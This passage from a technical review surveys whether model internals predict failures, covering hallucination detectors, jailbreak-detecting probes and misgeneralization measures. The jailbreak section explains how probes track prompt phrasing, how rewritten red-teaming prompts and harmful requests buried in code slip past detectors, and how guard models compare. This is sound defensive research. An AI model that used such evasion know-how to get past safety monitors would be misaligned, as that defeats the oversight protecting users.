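On the other tasks, the explanation is incomplete. If errors looked as ordinary as sound answers, AUROC would be 0.5, but for Mahalanobis distance it was below that in 9 of the 12 pairs and as low as 0.18, because the errors were usually closer to the centre. On RAGTruth, treating a smaller distance as the sign of an error would have given an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the model, which equals or beats all 46 scores used as intended. The same reversal would have made detection worse with Llama-2-13B on NonExistentRefusal, where errors tended to be farther from the centre and the AUROC was 0.60.

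One likely cause is the reference set. Errors made up between 57% and 96% of the answers in every pair. The reference answers came from the same tasks, so most of them were probably wrong too, in which case the distance measures how far an answer is from a typical mistake. Llama-2-7B answered 1,928 of the 2,000 questions about things that don't exist as if they were real. Its 72 refusals were the unusual answers, and they were farther from the reference answers than the errors were in 82% of pairs. Llama-2-13B refused 335 times, which would have made refusals more common in its reference set.

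Answer length probably also contributed. An average over hundreds of tokens varies less than an average over a few dozen, so long answers tend to lie nearer the centre. On RAGTruth, the long answers contained more errors.

The fit may also have been poor. Embeddings in these models have 4,096 or 5,120 coordinates, so 1,000 reference answers show no variation in more than 3,000 directions. The results for a hybrid score also suggest a poor fit. This score averages an answer's percentiles for perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, both relative to the reference answers, and in every pair its AUROC was within 0.01 of that for perplexity alone. This would happen if almost every new answer had a larger Mahalanobis distance than almost every reference answer, which is common when too many directions are fitted to too few examples. But robust density estimation works in fewer dimensions and still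 did badly, so a better fit would probably not have been enough.

### Likelihood, and how much of it is length

The likelihood of the answer was a better guide. Sequence probability is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Perplexity averages those token probabilities on a logarithmic scale, so the two measures can disagree. An answer of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a sequence probability of 0.35, and an answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has one of 0.006. The long answer is therefore more doubtful by sequence probability, but the short one is more doubtful by perplexity because its tokens are less probable on average.

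Claim-conditioned probability is designed to count only uncertainty that affects meaning. At each token, it takes the ten most probable alternatives and uses a second model to check which agree with the chosen word and which contradict it. The score therefore penalizes an answer when probability is split between 1843 and 1847, but not when it is split between synonyms. Claim-conditioned probability and sequence probability were among the best scores on average, and sequence probability needs no second model or extra answers.

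Some of that success came from differences in answer length. When Llama-2-13B answered from documents, 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. A constant error rate per sentence could explain this without any change in the model's internal state. If every sentence had a 10% chance of containing an unsupported statement, 27% of three-sentence answers would contain at least one, and so would 85% of 18-sentence answers. For this model and task, counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, while the best of the 46 scores reached 0.69.

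Agnimo and colleagues then compared answers of similar length. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability still worked for Mistral, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75, but their AUROCs fell to about chance or below for both Llama models. On RAGTruth, an operator could learn little from likelihood about the Llama models' answers beyond their length.

The evidence for likelihood is stronger on PreciseWikiQA, where sequence probability reached 0.71 and token count only 0.61. The practical benefit was still modest. Withholding the least probable answers first would have achieved 36% of the accuracy gain from a perfect ordering. Ranking RAGTruth answers by Mahalanobis distance gave −48% on the same scale, much worse than withholding answers at random.

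A score that did well on one task often did badly on another. Agnimo and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares how two tasks order each pair of scores. It is 1 if all the pairs agree, −1 if they all disagree, and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance. With the model held fixed, tau between tasks averaged 0.09 to 0.13. Ignoring ties, two tasks agreed on which of two scores was better only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings agreed more when the task stayed the same and the model changed, with tau at 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but only about 0.3 on the other two tasks. An engineer who picks the best score on short questions therefore has almost no reason to expect it to be the best for summaries.

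All three models date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Agnimo and colleagues chose them because RAGTruth contains human annotations of their answers. The models were also wrong on 86% to 93% of the PreciseWikiQA answers that counted. A current model makes far fewer mistakes on such questions, so a reference set of its answers would be mostly correct, and the reversal might disappear. But that change wouldn't by itself make an answer with the wrong year look different from one with the right year.

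### Distance from the prompt

Other researchers report that geometry does reveal hallucinations, but they measure something else. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, so the answer ought to stay close to what the prompt says. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, measure the gap between the two directly. They treat the embeddings of the prompt's tokens as one cloud of points and those of the answer's tokens as another, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

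MMD² = similarity within the prompt + similarity within the answer − 2 × similarity between them,

where each term is an average over pairs of tokens. If the similarities within the clouds are 0.6 and 0.5 and the similarity between them is also 0.5, the result is 0.1. If the similarity between them drops to 0.3, the result rises to 0.5. Because short texts can differ a lot by chance, Oblovatny and colleagues don't use this number directly. They reweight the tokens at random 2,048 times to estimate how large a gap chance would produce, and the score is higher the less chance can explain the real gap.

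On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, AUROC was 0.78 to 0.94 for models very similar to those Agnimo and colleagues tested. On the parts of RAGTruth they used, it was 0.64 to 0.69 for questions and 0.53 to 0.60 for summaries. A simple score based on the entropy of the model's token probabilities did about as well on RAGTruth, at 0.62 to 0.68 for questions and 0.53 to 0.60 for summaries.

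The method needs only a small number of labels. Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which each combine information from different tokens in their own way. Oblovatny and colleagues used labelled hallucinations to choose up to six heads whose embeddings best separated false answers from sound ones. For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, AUROC was 0.78 with the selected heads, compared with 0.55 with the embeddings of whole layers.

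They also tried selecting the heads without hallucination labels, using sentence pairs from SNLI or Multi-NLI instead. This was the closest the study came to testing on a new task, and the results were erratic. On SQuAD, Llama-2-13B scored 0.94 with heads chosen on SNLI but 0.43 with heads chosen on Multi-NLI, which poses the same kind of problem. On the RAGTruth questions, the choice mattered much less, and AUROC stayed between 0.59 and 0.69.

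### A density trained to exclude errors

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. Its detector, PCNET, compresses the embedding of the last token to 128 numbers and estimates how densely factual answers fill that part of the space. It treats low density as a sign of hallucination. The estimator is a probabilistic circuit, a network that combines simple distributions through sums and products and can compute the resulting density exactly in a single pass. With four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 on three question-answering benchmarks and 0.66 to 0.81 on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions.

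The word "anomaly" is misleading here, because PCNET learns from labelled hallucinations as well as labelled facts. Part of its training penalizes it whenever a hallucinated example's density is not lower than a factual one's by a set margin. The compression is trained at the same time, so it can move the hallucinations to low-density regions. This training would separate almost any two groups that a small network can tell apart. The result shows that the embeddings contain information about falsehood, which is valuable, but it does not show that false answers were unusual before training. PCNET is more like the refusal axis that Park and colleagues fitted to labelled jailbreaks than a measure of distance from ordinary inputs.

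It is also doubtful that the models made the errors themselves. One rival method, AutoFact, judges an answer by comparing its wording with a source passage. Its AUROC on each benchmark was the same for all four models, to within 0.01. This would be unlikely if each model had written its own answers, so the models probably processed a shared set of right and wrong ones. Testing whether a method can detect false statements in a given text is easier than testing whether it can catch a model's own mistakes, and a method that does the first may not do the second.

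PCNET needs few labels. On one benchmark, 100 examples were nearly enough, and Nielsen and colleagues used 500 by default. Their main results cover only tasks that were in the training data, and they acknowledge that collecting labels in a new domain may be costly. In their tests, methods that try to correct hallucinations at every token spoiled, on average, about 56% of the answers that had been right. Using PCNET to choose where to intervene protected 78% of those answers.

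### Counting directions

The D-Score needs no trained classifier. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a false statement may conflict with information the model has stored, and that this conflict adds directions to the model's embeddings. The method puts the embeddings of all the tokens in a text into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how strongly the embeddings extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The D-Score is the number of singular values above a cutoff, which is a fraction of the largest value. If the values are 100, 40, 15 and 4, and the cutoff is a tenth of the largest, the score is 3.

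On FAVA, a collection of texts with annotated factual errors, AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 for three models. On RAGTruth summaries, it was 0.57 to 0.62. At a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of the error-free FAVA texts, the score caught 13% to 18% of those with errors. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Raimondi and colleagues report the best layer for each model, whereas an engineer would have to choose the layer and thresholds beforehand, using labelled data. Some of the RAGTruth figures also don't concern a model's own mistakes, because Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B were given summaries that other models had written.

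Text length could again confound the score. A text can't have more directions than tokens, so longer texts can score higher, and on RAGTruth longer answers are more often wrong. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave checking it to future work, along with testing whether a threshold set on one dataset works on another.

In one experiment, they asked each model whether the FAVA texts contained hallucinations, then discarded the faulty texts that it had failed to recognize. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama-3-8B, though its subset had only 118 texts. It rose slightly for Vicuna and not at all for Llama-2-7B. We would expect a rise if an error left a trace only where the model had the information to contradict it. The painter's wrong birth year would then leave no trace if the model had never learned the right one.

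### Distance from the model's other answers

Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are divided among the groups. In its simplest form, it is 0 if ten answers all mean the same, 0.5 if they split eight to two, and 2.3 if all ten differ. EigenScore is a similar measure computed from the answers' embeddings, and it rises as they spread out in more directions.

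In the benchmark by Agnimo and colleagues, such scores worked best on short questions. Semantic density, which measures how well the sampled answers support the model's answer, averaged 0.75 on PreciseWikiQA, higher than any score in the table above. Semantic entropy reached 0.68 and EigenScore 0.61. On RAGTruth, all three were below 0.5.

Agreement is a good sign only if the model is usually right. Suppose eight of ten answers give the painter's birth year as 1847 and two give 1843. A score based on each answer's distance from the rest flags the two outliers whichever year is correct. If the correct year is 1847, the flagged answers are the errors, but if it is 1843, they are the only correct answers.

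Something like this seems to have happened on NonExistentRefusal. A score based on how differently the sampled answers were worded had an average AUROC of 0.30, and 0.25 for Llama-2-7B, so the samples usually varied more when the model had correctly refused. Refusals were so rare that they probably came on questions where the model's answers were divided, while the samples resembled each other on questions it reliably got wrong.

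A high error rate isn't enough to make agreement misleading. Errors were just as dominant on PreciseWikiQA, where disagreement remained a good warning. This may be because a model can give many different wrong years, so its guesses vary, but when it goes along with a false premise it makes much the same mistake each time, so its wrong answers agree.

### Why the choice of starting point matters

The negative and positive results conflict less than they appear to. Agnimo and colleagues show that wrong answers are not far from a general reference set, and none of the positive studies shows otherwise. Each positive study either measures distance from something else or uses labelled errors to decide what to measure. The headline figures also come from different tests. On RAGTruth, which three of the four studies used, neither the distance from the prompt nor the D-Score exceeded 0.69, while the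 best likelihood scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.76 depending on the model. Boundary distance, which Liu and colleagues tested on other questions, scored at roughly that level.

The best reference point for measuring distance depends on where there is evidence of the correct answer. Distance from the prompt is useful when the prompt contains the facts, as when a model summarizes a supplied report. It can't help with the painter's birth year if no document gives it, and it would miss an error that the model copied from the document. Distance from the model's other answers is useful when the model's guesses vary because it doesn't know the answer. Distance from a general reference set can show that an answer is an unfamiliar kind of text, but few hallucinations are unfamiliar in that way.

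All of these comparisons would miss some errors. If a model consistently replies that an adult can take 500 g of paracetamol, the answer reads like ordinary medical advice, repeats the wording of the question and matches the model's other answers. Likelihood wouldn't reveal the error either, because a model that always gives the same answer also gives it a high probability. A detector trained on labelled errors might catch it if those errors included similar ones.

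## Jailbreaks: whether scores track failure or the surface of the prompt

A jailbreak score can do well in tests without measuring how close a model is to complying. Researchers usually take harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so the score may reflect only differences in vocabulary or style. Even a perfect detector of harm can't distinguish harmful requests the model is about to refuse from those it is about to carry out.

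Much of the evidence comes from probes, which learn from labelled examples of harm and so start with more information than T3.

### Near-perfect accuracy on familiar datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to tell one dataset of harmful prompts from one dataset of harmless ones, using the embedding of each prompt's last token. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

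The probes' accuracy fell sharply on other datasets. For these tests, Wang and colleagues took the harmless training prompts from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows how many prompts the probes for Llama-3.1-8B classified correctly.

| Harmful training prompts | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
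|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points across the seven models, but their detailed results show a drop of only 4 to 21 points on Dolly and 56 to 99 points on the two harmful datasets. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, regardless of content.

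Sentence form may explain part of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most prompts in Alpaca and AdvBench are instructions. A probe that had learned only to tell questions from instructions would do well on its training datasets but miss nearly all of AdvBench.

These figures also depend on a threshold. HarmBench contains no harmless prompts, so accuracy on it can't show whether the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. The probe may still rank them correctly even though the threshold no longer works.

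A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets. Its accuracy was 84% to 100%, and above 95% in most cases, so the datasets are easy to separate by vocabulary. The probes may still have used something else, because two methods can reach the same answers in different ways. But probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the words, already reached 94% to 98%.

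### Bread instead of bombs

To separate the form of a request from its content, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless and keep the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless.

After GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, the share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues infer that the probes had learned how harmful requests are phrased. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, as in a question about how to kill a Python process.

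The cleaning test is good evidence that phrasing can trigger a probe. The rewording test is weaker because it used only harmless prompts. A probe that labels almost anything in an unfamiliar style as harmless would also score close to 100%, and the HarmBench results suggest that these probes tended to do this. Rewording the harmful originals too would have shown whether the probes could still detect them.

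The training data did little to make the probes learn more than this, because phrasing alone is enough to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones if the two are never phrased alike. The models' own answers were more informative. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, they classified at least 96% of the prompts correctly in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench.

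### When words are not enough

A probe can learn more than the surface of a prompt when its training data require it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, which contrasts safe prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. Each test used a type of prompt absent from the probe's training data. Across four models, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's.

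The embeddings therefore contain information about harm that word or letter counts don't capture. But on prompts from OR-Bench and Alpaca, the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

Tsatsos also applied each probe unchanged to two later models built from the same base model. Further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. The small change is not very surprising, because a probe measures position along one direction, and after a 35-degree rotation it still picks up about 82% of the separation between the groups (cos 35° ≈ 0.82). A probe can still rank prompts about as well after a model update, but AUROC doesn't show whether the old threshold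 still works.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Training on a wider range of data helps, but probes still do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, trained probes on all but one dataset at a time, and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.912 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Across four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

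The Llama probes caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench without training on either. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model caught at most 29% and 42%. The experiments differ in other ways, but more varied training is the most likely reason for the improvement.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognizing one of them was enough to label its prompts correctly. To make the probe rely on something else, Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, but average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another when the identifying directions were removed. Some directions seem to carry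 information about both source and harm, so removing them to hide the source also removes information about harm. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

Mahalanobis distance did worse than the probe, with an accuracy 5.8 points lower on left-out datasets.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar drop with 29 datasets, from 0.998 to 0.918 for the best probe. Another probe, a small neural network, had an average AUROC of 0.844 within each left-out dataset but only 0.747 when all prompts were ranked together. It could often rank prompts from the same dataset, but a given score meant different things in different datasets. Part of that difference may come from comparing scores from 29 separately trained versions of the probe.

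Even so, an imperfect probe can catch more jailbreaks than a guard model. Fomin's probe caught 60% of jailbreak prompts from left-out datasets, at a threshold that flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model, caught 29% while flagging 3.0% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard did much better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% compared with the probe's 65%.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

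If a model can recognize harm when asked, a probe might work better on embeddings taken after the question. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed the user's message with a short instruction to begin the response by labelling the input malicious or benign. They took the embedding at the end of that instruction and then removed the instruction, so the answer to the user stayed the same. They again tested each probe on datasets left out of its training.

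The table gives averages over the nine datasets that contained harmful prompts. The last two columns show the share of harmful prompts caught when the threshold flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Model | AUROC without instruction | AUROC with instruction | Caught without | Caught with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

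For Llama and Gemma, an instruction to label the input "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, improved AUROC about as much as an instruction to label it "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin conclude that the benefit to ranking comes from asking for a classification at all. Naming the real categories did help at the strict threshold, though results there varied a lot between datasets.

David and Fomin regard the A/B result as a partial answer to Wang and colleagues, because the added instruction contains no words associated with attacks. Such words in the instruction therefore can't explain the gain. But the user's prompt still contains trigger words, and the probe could be relying on those. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

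The probe would also be less useful in deployment than an AUROC of 0.94 suggests. If 1,000 of a million prompts were harmful, the Llama probe at the strict threshold would catch about 510 of them and flag 9,990 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 20 would be correct.

### A harmful request may still be refused

A score that detects harmful requests well may still predict failure poorly. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models on the same 200 HarmBench requests in ten languages. Without any jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 6% of the requests in English and 54% in Bengali. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 3% and 8%. A perfect harm detector would give a request the same score in both languages and for both models, even though Llama was nine times as likely to fail in Bengali as in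 English.

An operator who only wants to block harmful requests may not mind if a score tracks the surface of the prompt rather than failure, because blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway does little damage. In *SoK*, a systematic review and benchmark of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Hidden State Guard, a filter that classifies prompts by their embeddings. On two models, it cut successful attacks by at least 96% for 11 of 13 kinds of attack and by 20% to 49% for the other two.

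Xu and colleagues list the filter as needing an extra model but no access to the protected model's internals. If so, it can prevent failures without measuring anything about the protected model's state. They also found that the filter barely affected performance on mathematics and logic questions, but such questions look nothing like harmful requests. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test.

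### Where jailbreaks lie

Several studies plot embeddings in two or three dimensions to see whether jailbreaks form a separate region. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted seven families of jailbreak from Llama-3.1-8B beside four sets of harmless prompts. The families were scattered, and some partly overlapped with harmless prompts. Dang and colleagues warn that the plots alone can't show whether one direction in the full space separates safe from unsafe prompts. *SALLIE* (2026) found a similar overlap for text attacks, while attacks that used images formed more coherent groups.

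By contrast, Xu and colleagues' plot of a late layer shows harmless prompts in a tight cluster and successful jailbreaks well away from it. Differences in prompts, layers or plotting methods may explain the disagreement. Dang and colleagues used principal component analysis. Groups that are clearly separate in such a plot are also separate in the full space, but groups that overlap may be separate in one of the thousands of directions the plot leaves out. Xu and colleagues used t-SNE, which rearranges points to keep close neighbours together, so the size of a gap in the plot means little.

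In both comparisons, as in the probe tests, a gap between jailbreak prompts and ordinary ones may reflect style, because jailbreak prompts tend to be longer and more elaborate. Dang and colleagues' plots group prompts by attack family but don't mark which attacks succeeded.

The clearest evidence for a distinct region comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts both images and text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) compares harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks. The three groups were apart in the plot, and a linear classifier separated them almost perfectly in the original space. Telling successes from refusals is much closer to what a nearness-to-failure score needs. This result would be strong evidence if the successes and refusals involved the same requests in similar form. Otherwise,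 a difference in topic or style could also separate them.

### The same request, refused and answered

Xu and colleagues propose their own measure, depth of disruption. For each kind of attack, they average the embeddings of the prompts that succeeded, do the same for those that failed, and measure the distance between the two averages. For most attacks, this distance was largest in the last layer, just before the model chooses its words.

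This measure compares successes with failures of the same attack, which helps keep a jailbreak's style from being mistaken for its success. But a distance between averages doesn't show how much the groups overlap. Suppose two groups follow bell curves whose averages are 1 apart along some direction. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.1, position along that direction separates them almost perfectly, but if the standard deviation is 10, the AUROC is 0.53, which is close to chance.

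Successful and failed attacks may also differ in what they request. Atil and colleagues found that models usually resisted requests for harassment but were weaker against misinformation and cybercrime. If the same holds under attack, successful attacks will include more misinformation requests and fewer harassment requests than failed ones, and this difference in topic will make their average embeddings differ.

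A score can appear to predict jailbreak success when it detects only the topic of the request. In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 8 of 10 attempts at each of five misinformation requests and on 2 of 10 attempts at each of five harassment requests. A score of 1 for misinformation and 0 for harassment predicts success across all 100 attempts with an AUROC of 0.80, counting ties as half. Within any one request, all ten attempts get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

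The decisive test is therefore whether a score separates successful from failed jailbreak attempts at the same request. These attempts share a topic and level of harmfulness, so neither can explain a difference in scores. The attempts should also be worded as similarly as possible, and researchers should include harmless requests in the same wording to check that the score doesn't simply detect the jailbreak's style.

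Suitable data are easy to produce. To measure how consistent attacks are, Xu and colleagues tried each of 13 kinds of attack ten times on each of 12 questions. In 68 of the 156 combinations of attack and question, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Park and colleagues used a similar design, repeating the same requests and changing only the system prompt, but they fitted their refusal-related axis to all the requests together.

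Even a good score computed from a prompt's embedding couldn't separate successful from failed runs of the same prompt, because the embedding is identical every time. At best, the score could match the share of runs that fail.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares the graphs for each original request and its attacked version. These graphs map how features inside the model influence one another and the output. The extent to which an attack rerouted influence through other pathways predicted whether it would succeed, with a correlation of 0.46, but a simple measure of how much the graph changed did not. That correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and the reported significance implies only about 30 pairs of prompts. Still, the result suggests that the size of an internal change may matter less than which parts of the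 computation it affects.

### Prompts that someone has chosen

An adversary may choose prompts that score as ordinary, so results on a fixed test set may not hold in use. Fomin raises the same concern about holding out whole datasets, which tests a probe on unfamiliar prompts but not on prompts designed to evade it.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They set every threshold before testing, using data from different sources than the test data. The table compares a simple probe, which averages over all the tokens in a prompt, with the probe they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a classifier.

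| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-teaming prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1% | 70% | 48% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 2.4% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 9% | 21% |

The selected probe scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, so a long prompt can't average out a few harmful words. When a harmful request was placed within a very large amount of code, the averaging probe missed it 99% of the time and the selected probe missed it 3% of the time. Kramár and colleagues also had the probe pass uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

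These improvements hardly helped with the red-teaming prompts, which another model had rewritten to get past safeguards. This test also came closest to measuring failure, because Kramár and colleagues used an automated check to confirm that the responses were harmful. The rewriting model made one attempt per request. An earlier version of the test that allowed repeated attempts with feedback was not significantly more effective.

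## Misgeneralization: whether a model's geometry shows where it will break

A model can also fail without an attacker, because something it learned in training doesn't hold in new conditions. An image classifier may recognize cows in a field but not on a beach, because it learned to rely on the grass. This is called misgeneralization, because the classifier competently applies what it learned, but what it learned was wrong. If its embeddings depend on grass, engineers might be able to detect that before it fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

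Researchers use a model's geometry to predict which of several models will do worst in new conditions, which topics a given model will do badly on, or which individual inputs it will get wrong. A nearness-to-failure score has to work on individual inputs, and a measure that ranks models or topics well may not. Suppose a model answers 90% of law questions and 60% of physics questions correctly. A measure could predict both figures exactly and still give every physics question the same score, so it wouldn't show which ones the model will get wrong.

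### Choosing between models

Doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they understood the mechanism. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for similar warning signs of poor generalization in image classifiers, using only images of the classes the networks had trained on. They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 under many settings. Every network correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and 88% to 95% of new images from the same ten classes. To test a network on the different classes of CIFAR-100, they froze its features and trained a new linear classifier on them.

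Networks that did equally well on CIFAR-10 could differ widely on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was an inconsistent guide to these differences, as were the sparsity of the embeddings and scores based on the classifier's confidence. Measures of how many directions each class occupies in the embedding space did better. The simplest, the participation ratio, is

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

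taken over the principal directions of a class. Variances of 5 and 5 give 100 / 50 = 2 directions, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100 / 82 = 1.2. Effective dimension is a related measure that gives more weight to the points that matter most for telling the classes apart. The table shows correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100, from a conference poster by Chou and colleagues.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Effective dimension on CIFAR-10 |
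|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Networks that represented each class in fewer dimensions did worse on new classes. An earlier version of the work, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, reports the same pattern. Chou and colleagues suggest that this compression is a sign that a network relies on a few shortcuts, such as grass. Compression makes the training classes easier to separate, so training can reward a network for discarding variation needed to distinguish new classes. The pattern holds only among networks of similar accuracy, because untrained networks spread each class over very many dimensions and still generalize poorly.

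The paper then applies the rule to networks from PyTorch, a software library that offers an older and a newer set of weights for each of 20 designs. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, but on nine new datasets they did better only 37% of the time. The geometric rule did not clearly favor either set for five designs. For the 14 designs in the paper's results table, it picked the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%.

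Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same comparisons, only seven fewer than the rule. The rule favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and all seven extra successes come from a single design, WideResNet. For the two largest vision transformers, the rule was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

The tests also measure something narrower than misgeneralization. Each new dataset gets its own classifier, so poor accuracy means that the frozen features are hard to reuse, not that the original network would make a mistake. Chou and colleagues also tested the networks' own predictions on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, altered brightness or other damage. Accuracy on undamaged images best predicted accuracy on these damaged ones, and the link with compression disappeared. A cow on a beach resembles this second test in one respect, since the right label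 is still one that the network was trained to predict.

### Estimating accuracy in a new domain

Operators often have inputs from a new domain but not the correct answers. They can estimate a classifier's accuracy on these inputs by counting the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. These estimates tend to be too high, because classifiers can be very confident about images unlike any they trained on.

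Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, corrected for this with a distance check. For each new image, they averaged the distances to its 25 nearest neighbours in the training set. They counted a prediction as wrong, however confident it was, if this average exceeded a limit that 99% of ordinary images stay within. For example, if 850 of 1,000 predictions are confident but 100 of those are for distant images, the estimated accuracy drops from 85% to 75%. In 13 image classification tasks, including tissue slides and wildlife photographs, the check reduced the error of the estimates by a median of 27% compared with the best earlier method.

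This is good evidence that distance carries information about errors, but an accuracy estimate can be right for a whole dataset even when the method is wrong about many of its images. Suppose 40 of the 100 distant predictions are right, 40 of the 750 nearby confident ones are wrong, and all the unconfident ones are wrong. The true accuracy is then exactly 75%, matching the estimate, although the method misjudged 80 images.

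Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured dispersion, the average cosine distance between all pairs of texts in a batch, without using any training data. Their paper, *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, was presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. To see how dispersion relates to accuracy, they sorted benchmark questions by whether a model had answered them correctly, then assembled batches of 100 questions with a chosen share of right answers.

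With Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, dispersion rose steadily from 0.080 when every answer was wrong to 0.140 when every answer was right. The perplexity of the questions hardly changed and was slightly higher for the questions the model got right. Dispersion also rose with accuracy on other benchmarks, but on very different scales. A dispersion of 0.089 corresponded to 10% accuracy on MMLU and 100% on QuAIL, a test of reading comprehension. An operator who applied the MMLU scale to QuAIL would therefore mistake perfect accuracy for a 90% failure rate.

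Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is specific to one model and one dataset. Within MMLU, they used labels for 30% of the questions to fit and choose a curve that predicts accuracy from dispersion. Its predictions of accuracy on the rest were off by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average. But MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so counting the right answers in a random fifth of them would usually give the accuracy on the rest to within about 1 point.

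Dispersion is also measured across a batch, so it can't be calculated for a single question. Li and colleagues suggest sorting unlabelled questions by dispersion to find the hard ones, but they built the batches in their experiment from answers already known to be right or wrong. The subject of the questions may explain part of the pattern. If a model's mistakes are mostly in a few subjects, a batch of mistakes will contain similar questions and have low dispersion. Repeating the experiment within one subject would show how much of the pattern remains.

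### Concepts that interfere with each other

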